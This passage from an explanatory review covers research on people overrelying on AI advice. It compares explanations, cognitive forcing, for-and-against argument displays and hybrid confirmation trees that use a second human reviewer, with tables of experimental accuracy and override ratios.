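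The main evidence is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). In its five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog*. Fok and Weld's argument about verifying answers leads to a similar conclusion. Mishra and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they have an explanation.

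Cognitive forcing adds effort, so it conflicts with making suggestions easy to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies that left part of the work to the user. People looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They were given a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a result in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete solutions did. If extra effort were the reason people caught errors, partial solutions should have worked better.

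Making checks faster doesn't always help people catch more errors. When Grunde-McLaughlin's team linked an agent's checklist to its evidence, people found errors sooner but caught no more of them. Some predictions also can't be checked when the decision is made. A judge can verify the facts behind a bail score, but no explanation can show her whether the defendant will come to court next month. Faster checks are more promising for computer code, calculations and claims about a document, where the overseer can run a test or already has the answer in front of her.

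### Arguments for and against several answers

Most explanations support the answer the AI has chosen. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that AI should instead give people evidence for and against each option and let them choose, an approach he calls **evaluative AI**. People should be less likely to accept a wrong answer after reading a good argument against it.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a mock social network. For each report, people chose which law the post broke, such as the ban on incitement or the one on hate speech. One group had no AI help, a second saw one law recommended by the AI with a short reason, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several laws, with none selected. Each person with AI help handled one illegal post for which the AI was right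 and one for which it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, it gave the third group stronger arguments for the wrong law than for the right one.

| | One recommendation | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right law chosen when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right law chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is one of the largest in this literature. The gain was larger when the AI suggested a law that nearly fitted than when it suggested an irrelevant one, which people were more likely to notice anyway. The loss when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the researchers could not rule out a meaningful loss.

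Even a small loss matters if the AI is usually right. In the experiment it was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, their overall accuracy would be:

| AI's own accuracy | One recommendation | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 78% |
| 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 90% | 83% | 81% |
| 95% | 85% | 82% |

The for-and-against version works better than a single recommendation if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that, a single recommendation would be better, and following the AI without question would be better still. People might behave differently, though, with an AI they knew to be more accurate.

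People who saw the for-and-against version chose the right law more often, but the reasons they gave in their reports were no better. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of them asked for severe action, such as removing the post, compared with 81% of people who saw one recommendation, though this difference was not significant.

When Bansal's team highlighted evidence for both answers, accuracy did not significantly improve. One possible reason this result was less encouraging than Sekwenz's is that Bansal's participants still saw which answer the AI preferred, while Sekwenz's had to compare the arguments before choosing.

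### Letting a second person settle disagreements

The person in all these experiments still decides when to override the AI. The **hybrid confirmation tree**, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested on yes-or-no decisions, takes that choice away from her:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and the person doesn't see the AI's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
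3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's advice, and that answer becomes the decision.

Under this procedure, nobody has to work out whether the AI is wrong this time. It loses only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, and all the errors are independent. Both people then reject a wrong AI answer with probability *h*² and a right one with probability (1 − *h*)², so the override ratio is

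*q*/*p* = *h*² / (1 − *h*)².

Two people who are each right 75% of the time reach a ratio of nine, so the tree improves on any AI that is right less than 90% of the time. One such person who overrode the AI whenever she disagreed with it would have a ratio of only three.

Errors by people and AI aren't really independent, because a blurred photograph, for example, is hard for both. Berger and colleagues therefore tried the method on ten existing data sets, with tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same cases without AI, and worked out what the tree would have decided for each pair. They then compared these decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

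The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the data were pooled. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who had explanations as well as advice. It did worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person would mostly be guessing and could do little to settle a disagreement.

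The gain did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree reached the right decision 11.9 points less often than people with advice did. When the AI was right, the tree did so 10.4 points more often. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so for every 1,000 cases this means about 80 more right decisions of one kind and 27 fewer of the other. The difference shows most clearly in cases where the first person and the AI disagreed:

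| | One person with advice | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 66% | 29% |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answer | 80% | 47% |
| Override ratio in disagreements | 1.2 | 1.6 |

People with advice mostly kept their own first answer, whether or not it was right. The tree was more selective, but the AI was right about 1.6 times as often as it was wrong in these disagreements, so on average the tree did only about as well as following the AI. The tree also lets through every error that the first person and the AI share, because nobody reviews those cases again.

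The better method therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On these figures, giving one person advice is better if an uncorrected AI error does more than about three times as much harm as a mistaken override. A clinic that worries mainly about the tumours its AI misses might reasonably prefer that method.

The tree also takes more human time. It needed the second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews, so 1,000 cases would take 1,220 to 1,490 human judgments instead of 1,000. An organisation can save its best people for the second role. In the five data sets where the researchers could compare individuals, the weakest third of people gained 17 points over ordinary advice when someone from the top third settled disagreements. When the second person also came from the weakest third, the tree did slightly worse than ordinary advice.

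All these results are calculated from judgments that people had already made. In a real clinic, the second doctor would know that each case had caused a disagreement and might judge it differently. The comparison also gave the tree up to 50% more human judgments than the advice method, so part of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person. To separate the tree's effect from the extra person's, a trial would need to have a second person review some of the advised decisions too, so that each group had the same total number of human judgments.
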